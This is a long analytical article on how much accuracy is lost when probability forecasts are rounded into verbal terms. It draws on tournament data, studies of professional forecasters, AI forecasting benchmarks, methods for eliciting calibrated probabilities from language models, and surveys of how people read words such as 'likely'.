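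Extreme forecasts are especially easy when a question is about to close. The researchers set aside 109,240 "lay-ups", which were forecasts of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent made in a question's last two weeks, and split the other 779,088 forecasts into three equal groups by how far ahead people were forecasting. The results were broadly the same in each group, so lay-ups do not explain the value of precision. Sorting questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics also did little to predict where precision was most valuable.

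### How many bins can people use?

To measure how finely people could distinguish probabilities, Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts on each question into more and more bins. They stopped at the smallest number of bins for which the median loss of accuracy was no longer statistically significant. That number averaged 6.1 across all questions and was more than seven on 42 percent of them.

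The researchers repeated the exercise for each person. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, or steps of about 9 percentage points. Ordinary forecasters had far fewer. In the researchers' simplest regression, the estimate for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster was about 3.6 bins, roughly half the number of official terms.

Skill was one of the strongest predictors. In the regression with all the predictors, an improvement of one standard deviation in a person's Brier score was associated with 1.7 more bins. The hour of training was associated with about 0.65 more and teamwork with about 0.5 more. The project had assigned both at random, so they probably caused these increases. Education, numeracy and tests of reasoning predicted almost nothing once the researchers had accounted for skill, so Kent's "poets" may be able to give useful numbers too.

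About half of all forecasts were multiples of 10 percent, and another quarter were odd multiples of 5, such as 15 or 35 percent. Forecasters who used multiples of 10 less often could not distinguish more probability bins than other forecasters could.

### A loss too small to detect

The method finds the point at which the loss from rounding becomes too small to detect, and that point depends on how much data there is. The results therefore don't show that ordinary forecasters can use only three or four categories, or that anything finer is noise. People who answered more questions appeared able to use more bins, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of this came from experience and how much from the greater statistical power of a longer record.

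Detecting the accuracy lost to rounding can take many questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes forecasts that are spread evenly over the scale. Rounding them to equal bins worsens the average score only slightly, but on a single question luck can make the rounded forecast look better or worse by much more than that. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of independent questions needed is roughly 50 times the square of the number of bins.

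| Bins | Average rise in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0208 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 430 |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 4,900 |

This calculation does not reproduce the researchers' results, because it tests the average loss and they tested the median with a rank-based method. It does show that nobody could demonstrate the use of ten bins by answering a few hundred questions, even if every forecast was correct to the percentage point. The figures of 3.6 and 11.3 bins are therefore better read as the precision that can be shown with this data than as the limit of what people can use.

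The same problem probably explains an apparent conflict with earlier results from the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers rounded forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 or 33 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 10 significantly reduced superforecasters' accuracy, but the other groups showed no significant loss until forecasts were rounded to the nearest 33. The later study found significant losses for ordinary forecasters with seven bins. It is more plausible that the loss grows gradually with skill, and that small samples fail to detect it in less skilled forecasters, than that a second digit suddenly becomes useful at some level of skill.

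Statistical significance can also make a loss seem larger than it is. The loss from the official terms is highly significant but only about 0.001 on the Brier score. Friedman and colleagues concede that a shift of a few percentage points often doesn't change a decision. They argue for keeping the extra precision because officials make many such decisions and cannot know in advance which ones a small difference would change.

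### Would the result hold outside the tournament?

The researchers rounded the numbers that forecasters had already given to infer how much accuracy they would have lost by answering in words, which nobody in the tournament was told to do. They defend this by arguing that an analyst must first decide roughly where a judgment falls on the scale to choose the right official term. They also point out that a forecast of "high confidence" cannot be scored without guessing whether it means 70 or 90 percent.

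That defence is reasonable for a scale with printed definitions but weaker for ordinary speech, because someone who says "probably" may never have thought of a number. Asking for a percentage might make people think harder, which would make the full benefit of numbers larger than the rounding loss. It might also give them false confidence, which would make the benefit smaller. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to use words or numbers could separate these effects from the effect of rounding.

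The forecasters were also volunteers, 83 percent of them men, and the study included only those who made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Professional analysts have more training and practice, which might let them use more bins. They may also have reasons to hedge that volunteers competing on accuracy do not have.

People made the tournament forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of events five or ten years away, where there may be less information for a precise number to convey. IARPA also had to word every question clearly enough for someone to judge the outcome, and questions in real life are often harder to score. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of 2,897 Canadian intelligence forecasts in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes found a third of the predicted outcomes too vague to score, and a percentage may add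 little to a claim that vague.

Finally, the tournament covered only future events. Advisers are often asked about the present, such as whether a country already has a secret weapons programme. Friedman and colleagues expect people to be more precise about the present, because they don't have to allow for what might still change, but could not test this with the tournament's data.

### Round numbers and extra digits elsewhere

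Hobbyists have run similar tests on forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. One rounded the odds instead of the percentages, which treats the step from 1 to 2 percent as a large one. The charts, read by eye, suggest that less rounding was needed to worsen the score of the site's own weighted combination of forecasts than that of the plain community forecast. Another hobbyist added random noise to the forecasts, because rounding can improve a small set of scores by luck. Across several collections of forecasts, it generally took less noise to worsen the scores of the more accurate ones. Both results fit the tournament's finding that precision helps the best forecasters most, but they are too rough to show how much accuracy is lost.

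In *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, Clements (2021) studied a larger body of evidence, a quarterly survey in which American professional forecasters give the probability that the country's output will fall. Between 1981 and 2019, about 85 percent of their probabilities for the current quarter were multiples of 5 percent, and more than half were multiples of 10. When forecasts of zero are excluded, those who more often rounded to multiples of 10 had clearly worse scores. Forecasts of zero usually reflected a correct belief that a fall was very unlikely.

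Poor forecasters may round more often, so a link between rounding and worse scores doesn't show that rounding itself loses much accuracy. To separate the two explanations, Clements simulated forecasters who used their information well and then rounded some of their answers to the nearest 10 percent. Rounding made their scores worse by less than half a percent. This agrees with the formula for rounding loss, in which rounding to steps of 10 points adds about 0.0008 to the score. Rounding 40 percent of the time therefore adds about 0.0003, which is 0.3 percent of a typical simulated score of 0.114.

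The real forecasters had much more to gain from using their information better. Clements estimated the probability of a fall implied by each person's forecast of economic growth. For 27 of the 36 people with long enough records, these estimates for the current quarter were more accurate than the probabilities the person had given, and for 16 of them the improvement was over 10 percent. He also found little consistent evidence that people rounded more when they were less certain, so a forecast of "30 percent" may not indicate more doubt than one of "32 percent".

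Forecasts with extra digits can even be less accurate. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Overprecise forecasts*, examined 389,467 forecasts of American companies' earnings per share, made by financial analysts between 1986 and 2015. They identified forecasts with more decimal places than was usual among analysts covering the same company that year. In 2015, for example, 17 of the 20 analysts covering Monsanto gave two decimal places, and the other three analysts gave three.

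About 5 percent of the forecasts were overprecise in this sense, and they were slightly less accurate than the rest. On a scale from 0 for the worst analyst of a company to 1 for the best, they scored 0.018 lower after allowing for other differences. The average score was 0.64. The forecasts remained less accurate when Dong and colleagues cut off the extra digits, so the digits themselves did not cause the difference. Inexperience is a likelier cause. Analysts with two years' experience gave too many digits in 6.8 percent of their forecasts, compared with 1.2 percent for those with 23 years. The researchers suggest that newer analysts trust the output of their financial models too much.

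These were forecasts of amounts, not probabilities, so the size of the effect does not carry over to the tournament. They do show that a reader should not judge a forecaster by the number of digits in a forecast. Investors seem to have partly learned this, since share prices initially moved less in response to overprecise forecasts. Prices kept adjusting over the following weeks, which suggests that investors had still trusted those forecasts too much at first.

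## How much would rounding cost an AI forecaster?

In the tournament, superforecasters lost far more accuracy from coarse language than other people did. The loss for an AI adviser therefore depends on how well it forecasts, and the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

### How well AI systems forecast

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings for August 20, when the field was close and the leading bot had 661 points to the leading person's 621.

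Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won in summer 2026 by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

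The points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means the bots typically gave that outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 means 0.3 percent less. Suppose an AI system gives a 90 percent chance to events that happen 90 percent of the time. Replacing the number with "very likely", read as 87.5 percent, lowers the system's score on the same scale by an average of 0.3 points per question, about as much as the 0.26-point gap between the bots and the professionals. Replacing it with "I think", read as 75 percent, lowers the score by 7 points.

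Another comparison uses ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets and from statistical series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it calls this a small sample.

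There is also some doubt about where the skill comes from. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of them scored worse than that price and that none clearly beat it. A system can do well on such questions by staying close to the market, but someone asking whether their own supplier will go bankrupt usually has no market to consult.

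Most people also use general models rather than specialised forecasting systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems. He thinks the open problem is how far accuracy falls on less conventional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. A reasonable guess is that a good AI adviser today is between the tournament's average forecaster and its superforecasters in skill.

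### Why skill raises the cost

Suppose an adviser states a probability p for events that happen with frequency q, and a word replaces p with the value m. The expected Brier score changes by

(q − m)² − (q − p)².

The first term is the error after rounding and the second is the error before it. Skilled forecasters have little error before rounding, so rounding can't reduce it by much. They also make more extreme forecasts, which are further from the middle of a wide bin.

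For example, one adviser knows only that 80 percent of companies in a certain position fail, so it gives each of them an 80 percent chance of failure. Rounding that to "I think", which stands for 75 percent, adds 0.0025 to the expected score. A better adviser can tell that half of these companies have a 98 percent chance of failure and the other half 62 percent. Rounding both to "I think" adds 0.035 on average, fourteen times as much, because it loses the distinction that made this adviser better. The official US terms would keep most of that distinction, since they have a narrow bin for chances of 95 to 99 percent.

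All this assumes that p is close to q. If the model is badly overconfident, the second term is larger than the first and rounding improves the score. How close p is to q depends partly on how the developer gets a probability from the model.

### Getting a probability from a language model

The developer can simply ask for a percentage. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using the same 100 yes-or-no questions. No prompt did significantly better than a plain request for a percentage. Two did significantly worse, including one that instructed the models to use Bayesian reasoning. That prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, averaging 20 points from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the plain request. The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, not much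 better than the 0.25 for always answering "50 percent", so these older models had little accuracy to lose through rounding.

Another method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next token, the small unit of text it writes in. When the model is about to write a percentage, it might give "60" a probability of 0.5, "65" a probability of 0.3 and "70" a probability of 0.2. Its written answer would usually be one of these round numbers, but their weighted average is 63.5 percent. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a forecasting system that uses this idea with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. It also searched the news and recalibrated its answers, and the test covered only 72 forecasts, so it is unclear how much the averaging helped.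 Many commercial providers hide token probabilities, so their customers can't use this method.

Repeated sampling works with any model. Metaculus has its own bots answer each question five times and submits a combination of the forecasts. A developer can also ask a factual question ten times and count how many answers agree. Ten answers allow only eleven levels of confidence, and the count is noisy. If a model would give the same answer 70 percent of the time in the long run, the share among ten answers has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, about the width of one of seven equal bins. More samples reduce the noise, but agreement measures only consistency, and a model can repeat a mistake every time.

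Finally, developers can train a model to state better probabilities. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from a prediction market. The model searched a news archive that stopped at the date of the forecast, stated a probability for each outcome, and received a reward based on the Brier score. On later events its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it is not comparable with the other scores here. *ALPHABET* divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, between the probability its evidence supports and the one it states. Training narrowed both gaps, including the reporting gap, which is the only one that rounding widens.

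Ye and colleagues also show how training can make a model overconfident even when the score rewards honesty. A common method has the model answer the same question several times and divides the rewards by their spread. Suppose the right answer is 70 percent and the model's attempts lie close to it. Under the Brier score, the spread of the rewards when the event happens is less than half the spread when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives extra weight to the cases where the event happens. By the formula in *ALPHABET*, the training then pushes the model toward about 84 percent, and toward higher values as its answers rise. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

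### Overconfidence and round numbers

A model can express different levels of confidence in words and in numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. They compared the models' ordinary answers, their answers when told to hedge if unsure, and the percentages the models gave when asked. To score the words, they trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident different phrases sound.

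The table gives two measures for four of the models. The calibration gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between the confidence a model expressed and how often it was right. Separation is the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, so 50 percent is no better than a coin toss.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary words | Told to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
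| GPT-5 | Calibration gap | 47 | 47 | 43 |
| | Separation | 50% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | Calibration gap | 48 | 34 | 29 |
| | Separation | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Calibration gap | 54 | 20 | 49 |
| | Separation | 62% | 82% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Calibration gap | 66 | 63 | 56 |
| | Separation | 47% | 56% | 73% |

These errors are much larger than any rounding loss. A calibration gap of 43 points adds at least 0.43², or about 0.18, to the Brier score, roughly nine times as much as rounding evenly spread forecasts to two bins. The models date from 2025 and the questions were hard, so the figures are weak evidence about today's forecasting systems. A bot that was overconfident by 40 points could not have come close to the professionals under a logarithmic score. The figures are more useful as a warning about assistants that answer obscure questions from memory.

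A reader could not use Claude Sonnet 4's percentages to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but could use its hedges when the prompt asked for them. The reverse was true of GPT-5. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's percentage is a more precise version of what it would have said in words.

Much less is known about whether models favour round numbers, as people do. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts warned against round numbers, and scores got worse by 0.011, which could be chance. The researchers did not report how often the models rounded. The habit would probably matter little, since rounding every forecast to the nearest 5 percentage points adds about 0.0002 to the Brier score. But rounding 1 percent to 0 could be expensive for someone deciding whether to buy insurance.

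### Training a model to use words or numbers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same open model, OLMo2 13B, to express confidence in either words or numbers. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured what share of the others were consistent with each one. For the verbal version, they rewrote each answer with one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", that matched its consistency, and trained the model on the rewritten answers. For the numerical version, they trained the model to predict the consistency figure directly.

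The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the confidence a model expresses and its consistency. A model scores about 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to its consistency.

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trained on words | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained on numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Numbers were more accurate than words by only 1 to 3 points, and part of that gap may come from the scoring, since another model rated how confident the words sounded. Both were off by about 20 points on average. With errors that large, the few points lost by using nine hedges instead of a continuous scale make little difference. They would matter more for a model that could estimate its own consistency accurately.

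Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. OLMo2 answered only about a fifth of the PopQA questions correctly, and a model that is consistently wrong can be perfectly faithful and still mislead its users. Tao and colleagues did check correctness after training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to use five levels of verbal confidence. On Natural Questions, its calibration gap fell from 44 points to 28, compared with 66 for the untrained model's stated numbers. On SimpleQA, the gap fell only from 78 to 76.

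### How many levels do a model's hedges convey?

The rounding loss depends on how many levels of confidence a user can recover from the model's words. Users can recover the most when the model knows the probability and chooses from a list of terms. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions centred on values from 5 to 95 percent and asked them to choose one of seven terms. GPT-5.4 always gave the same term for the same probability and moved to higher terms as the probability rose. Based on published definitions of the terms, its choices were on average 8 percentage points away from the true value. Seven of the other models missed by 24 to 41 points. Only four of the nine models used all seven terms.

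Without a list, models convey less. Eikema and colleagues' trained model had nine hedges but used them unevenly. On PopQA, "impossible" made up 34 percent of its answers and "unlikely" only 3 percent. By their counts, two answers chosen at random had a 20 percent chance of carrying the same hedge, the same as if the model had used five hedges equally often. A calculation based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare hedges, gives the equivalent of about six. Even six is too high, because two hedges convey different levels only if the answers that carry them differ in how likely they are to be right.

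Models without such training are at the bottom of the range. GPT-5's ordinary wording on SimpleQA showed which answer it favoured but not how likely that answer was to be right. For a yes-or-no question, that is two bins. When a prompt asks a model to hedge, or when the model declines to answer some questions, users can often distinguish a plain assertion, a hedged one and a near toss-up. Three bins is therefore a fair guess for ordinary hedging, with two for a model that hedges at random and seven for one that follows a printed scale. Nobody seems to have measured the number of bins for forecasts.

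### Low, middle and high estimates

To turn these levels into a loss, we need to assume something about the forecasts. Take an AI adviser that is perfectly calibrated and gives chances of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 18, 30 and 42 percent equally often, along with their opposites, from 99 down to 58. Its expected Brier score is 0.106, between the averages for all tournament forecasters and for superforecasters. The other assumptions are these:

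- The adviser chooses the word whose range contains its probability.
- The user reads the word as the midpoint of that range, so there is no interpretation loss.
- The user chooses between two actions, and users' decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.
- A wrong decision puts $10 million at stake, in the sense of L in the earlier formulas.

| Estimate | How the adviser speaks | Rise in Brier score | Average regret, % of L | Average regret | Rough figure for superforecasters |
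|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Official seven terms | 0.0019 | 0.10% | $9,600 | $2,700 |
| Middle | Three equal bins | 0.0120 | 0.60% | $60,000 | $88,000 |
| High | Two equal bins | 0.0296 | 1.48% | $148,000 | $230,000 |

The last column repeats the estimates from the tournament's median scores. They differ from the new ones by a factor of up to four, which gives a rough idea of how much the cost depends on the mix of forecasts. Superforecasters' typical forecasts were more extreme than this adviser's, so rounding them to two or three bins costs more and rounding them to the official terms costs less. An adviser that used five equal bins, similar to what Eikema and colleagues' training achieved, would lose about $20,000.

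Experience with the adviser would reduce the loss. A user who had learned that "I think" comes before claims that are true 85 percent of the time would read it as 85 percent instead of 75. The loss would then fall from $148,000 to $94,000 with two bins, and from $60,000 to $45,000 with three. The remaining loss is grouping regret, which experience cannot remove.

The assumption most likely to fail is calibration.

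### When the number is worse than the word

Suppose a firm asks an AI adviser whether its main supplier will collapse this year. A collapse would cost $10 million and switching suppliers now would cost $8.5 million, so the firm should switch only if the chance of a collapse is above 85 percent. The adviser's estimate is 95 percent, but only 75 percent of the events it gave that probability in the past have happened.

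The firm switches, spending $8.5 million to avoid an expected loss of $7.5 million. This leaves it $1 million worse off in expectation, which is 10 percent of the stakes and almost seven times the high estimate for the loss from rounding. If the adviser had said "likely", the firm would have assumed about 67.5 percent and stayed with its supplier, which was the right choice.

But on the official scale, 95 percent is on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain". An adviser that rounded its 95 percent would have used one of those terms instead of "likely", and the firm would have switched on hearing either.

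| What the firm hears | Chance it assumes | Does it switch? | Regret, % of L | Average regret over all thresholds, % of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95 percent" | 95% | Yes | 10% | 2.0% |
| "Almost certain" | 97% | Yes | 10% | 2.4% |
| "Very likely" | 87.5% | Yes | 10% | 0.8% |
| "High confidence" | 83.3% | No | 0% | 0.3% |
| "Likely" | 67.5% | No | 0% | 0.3% |
| "I think", or a recalibrated "75 percent" | 75% | No | 0% | 0% |

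Words protect the firm if they are so coarse that they pull every strong claim toward the middle, as "I think" does, or if the model chooses them by a better method than it uses for its numbers, as Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done on SimpleQA. The firm can't rely on either. A different firm, which should switch at 70 percent, would be right to act on the adviser's "95 percent", but "likely" would lead it to stay put and lose 5 percent of the stakes. A recalibrated "75 percent" would lead both firms to the right decision.

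Overconfidence of this size is easy to spot if someone keeps a record. A calibrated adviser who gives 20 events a 95 percent chance should get one wrong on average. This adviser would get five wrong. A calibrated adviser would get that many wrong in only about one of every 400 sets of 20. Rounding losses are much smaller and take more care to measure.

### Measuring the loss for a particular model

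To measure the loss from rounding in its own model, a developer first needs forecasts with known outcomes. The events must come after the end of the model's training data, and any search tool must return only what was available on the date of the forecast, as in Ye and colleagues' archive. Otherwise the model may look up the answer and appear far more precise than it is. If users will not have a market price, the test should not give the model one either. For each question, the developer should record the model's percentage and, in a separate run, the answer it would ordinarily give in words.

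The developer next splits the questions into two groups and uses the first to work out how to recalibrate the model's probabilities. Soru and Marshall similarly recalibrated their system on half of their data. All forecasts about one event must go into the same group, because otherwise the correction could be fitted to an outcome it is later tested on. The developer then applies the correction to the second group. Without recalibration, the test would mix up the harm from rounding with the benefit of making an overconfident model's forecasts less extreme.

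The developer can now round the corrected probabilities to two, three and seven bins and compare Brier scores before and after. It should report the average change in the score, not the average percentage change. If users' thresholds are evenly spread, half the average change is the regret as a share of L. A developer who knows its users' thresholds can calculate their regret directly.

Rounding measures what the model would lose if it turned its numbers into words consistently. To measure what happens in practice, the developer can use the recorded verbal answers. The developer assigns each phrase the share of claims using it that came true in the first group, then scores those values on the second group. This comparison will show whether the model's words are better than its numbers.

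To see how much of the result is luck, the developer should draw questions at random from the second group, with replacement, until the sample is as large as that group, and then recalculate the loss. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the losses give a 95 percent confidence interval. Each draw must include all the forecasts on a question, as it does when Ye and colleagues resample by event.

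The main obstacle to measuring the loss from rounding is sample size. Detecting the loss from three bins takes about 430 questions when forecasts are evenly spread, and Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison with professionals had only 63 yes-or-no questions. An AI system can answer 430 questions in a day, but the developer still has to wait for the outcomes. If the model has already passed a calibration check, the developer can calculate its expected loss without them. That loss is the average of (p − m)², where p is the forecast and m is its rounded value, so it can be calculated from thousands of forecasts on the day the model makes them.

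## What probability do people hear when an AI says "likely"?

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that users take "likely" to mean 67.5 percent, the middle of the official US range. Real readers attach very different numbers to the word. The loss from their misreadings is probably several times the loss from rounding to the official terms.

### How far readers disagree

The largest open dataset on the question comes from an online quiz. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, asked more than 5,000 people to put a percentage on each of 19 phrases, shown in random order and without a surrounding sentence. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and spreads. The table gives ten of the phrases, and its third column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

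| Phrase | Average | Middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3.9% | 1–10% | 6.0 points |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2% | 1–20% | 12.4 |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Might happen | 40.0% | 15–60% | 17.7 |
| About even | 50.0% | 50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Probable | 71.4% | 60–85% | 12.0 |
| Likely | 72.6% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
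| Highly likely | 85.3% | 75–95% | 10.9 |
| Almost certain | 94.0% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

People agree on phrases that name the middle of the scale, and they mostly agree on phrases for the ends. They disagree most about phrases such as "might happen", which commit the speaker to very little. Answers for "realistic possibility" have the widest spread. Half of the quiz takers put it at 60 percent or more, although in Britain it officially means a 40 to 50 percent chance, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*.

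Most of the quiz takers were well-educated native English speakers, so the general public may disagree more. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian, and asked what the writers meant. The standard deviation of their answers was about 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely", and about 21 for "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

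An individual interprets "likely" more consistently than a group does. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may always take the word to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75, although some studies find that a person's interpretation also shifts with context. A regular user can therefore get used to an AI adviser's vocabulary, but the adviser can't pick a word that all readers will interpret the same way.

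### Negative wording, rare events and severe ones

Wintle and colleagues offer two possible reasons why negative words produce more disagreement. "Likely" makes readers think about why something would happen, while "unlikely" makes them think about its absence. People also notice events that happen more than events that don't, so they have less practice judging low probabilities.

In Kucharski's quiz the difference was only 1 or 2 points, and misreading may explain some of it. Kucharski drops the most extreme answers from his analysis in case people read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", whereas Thimons's figures include them. If one person in a hundred made that mistake, it would account for about half of the variance in answers for "highly unlikely". Someone skimming a chatbot's answer could easily make the same mistake, so an estimate of the harm should include such misreadings.

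Negative wording can also change a decision without changing the probability people hear. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had interpreted both phrases as meaning the same probability.

People often use "likely" for lower probabilities when an event is rare and dangerous. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked Scotland's professional avalanche forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Of the 19 who replied, ten said 50 or fewer, and one said 8. A forecaster may think it irresponsible to call a 10 percent chance "unlikely" when the person crossing the slope could die. The answers may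 also reflect the base rate, since by one estimate the chance of triggering an avalanche is at most 10 percent even when the official danger level is "high".

The form of the question also affected the answers. Members of the public who answered in slopes out of 100 put "likely" at 50 percent on average, while those who gave a percentage or a degree of certainty averaged about 64. Part of the spread in any such survey therefore comes from how people turn a feeling into a number.

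Readers can reasonably use the base rate to interpret a vague word. If "likely" could mean anything from 55 to 80 percent and the event is rare, the lower end is the better guess. But a good AI adviser has already accounted for the base rate, so a reader who interprets its "likely" as 40 percent because the event is rare counts the base rate twice.

Side-effect labels show how large the mismatch can be for small risks. Medicine leaflets in the European Union use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines older studies into a table of human ratings for 115 phrases, in which "rare" averages 7 percent. That is 70 times the highest rate the leaflets use it for, although the raters were not reading leaflets and might have given lower numbers if they had been. A patient who reads "rare"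 as 7 percent, but would accept the drug only if the risk were below 1 percent, could wrongly refuse it.

In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, Ballon imagines a doctor who tells a patient that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1 or 2 percent. Quiz takers put that word at 19 percent on average. In the same table of 115 phrases, "fair chance" averages 51 percent, but the Joint Chiefs meant 30 percent when they used it.

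### What misreading costs

If decision thresholds are spread evenly, average regret is half the squared gap between the probability the reader assumes and the true one. Suppose an adviser uses a word to mean m, and readers take it to mean μ on average, with a standard deviation of s. The average squared gap is then

s² + (μ − m)².

If readers' interpretations were right on average but had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the Brier score would rise by 0.15², or 0.0225, and readers would lose 1.1 percent of L, the loss at stake. That is about thirteen times the loss from rounding to seven equal bins.

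The next table replaces the 15 points with the published spread of quiz answers for each official US term, with $10 million at stake. The quiz did not include "very unlikely", "very likely" or "roughly even chance", so the figures for those terms come from "highly unlikely", "highly likely" and "about even".

| Official term | Official midpoint | Average reading | Rise in Brier score | Average regret, % of L | Average regret |
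|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 3% | 3.9% | 0.0037 | 0.18% | $18,000 |
| Very unlikely | 12.5% | 9.2% | 0.0165 | 0.82% | $82,000 |
| Unlikely | 32.5% | 19.0% | 0.0310 | 1.55% | $155,000 |
| Roughly even chance | 50% | 50.0% | 0.0014 | 0.07% | $7,000 |
| Likely | 67.5% | 72.6% | 0.0132 | 0.66% | $66,000 |
| Very likely | 87.5% | 85.3% | 0.0124 | 0.62% | $62,000 |
| Almost certain | 97% | 94.0% | 0.0043 | 0.21% | $21,000 |

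"Unlikely" causes the largest loss of any term, mainly because its official definition covers 20 to 45 percent, while at least half of the quiz takers put the word at 20 percent or below.

An adviser's total loss depends on how often it uses each term. For the calibrated adviser in the previous section, rounding to the official terms cost $9,600. If its users read those terms as the quiz takers did, the total loss would be about $80,000, including about $71,000 of interpretation loss. The total would be only $60,000 if the adviser used just three levels of confidence and everyone understood them.

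About $47,000 of the interpretation loss comes from disagreement among readers and would remain even if the adviser's meaning matched the average reading of every word. The total loss rises to about $135,000 with the wider spreads that Wintle and colleagues found for four of the terms. All these figures assume that people act on the numbers they give in surveys, which is doubtful for anyone who hears "likely" without thinking of a number.

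### What models take the words to mean

An AI adviser may also attach a different number to a word than its users do. In a study in *npj Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen compared people's readings of 17 phrases with those of several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and ERNIE-4.0. The models put numbers on the phrases in dozens of scenarios, some of them in Chinese. According to Ballon, the models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases. They were close to people at the ends of the scale and furthest away on middling words such as "likely" and "probable". People put "likely" at about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it nearer to four-fifths.

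The headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) turns this into a claim that chatbots mean 80 percent when they say "likely" and people take it to mean 65 percent. A gap of that size would by itself lose 1.1 percent of L. But the experiment tested how models read the word, and a model that reads "likely" as 80 percent might still write it when its own estimate is 65 percent. The human figure also varies between samples. People who took Kucharski's quiz averaged 73 percent, which would halve the gap and reduce the loss by about three-quarters.

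A larger comparison in August 2026 found smaller gaps for most words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions ten times, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37 percent. People also disagreed with each other about that word, some placing it near zero and others near 50 percent.

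For most of the other words, the models' numbers were slightly higher than people's. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models are about 5 points higher per word. A difference of that size would lose only 0.15 percent of L. In Kucharski's quiz, the two human averages add up to 92, which reduces the difference to 2 points per word. The average gap between models and people therefore matters much less than the disagreement among people.

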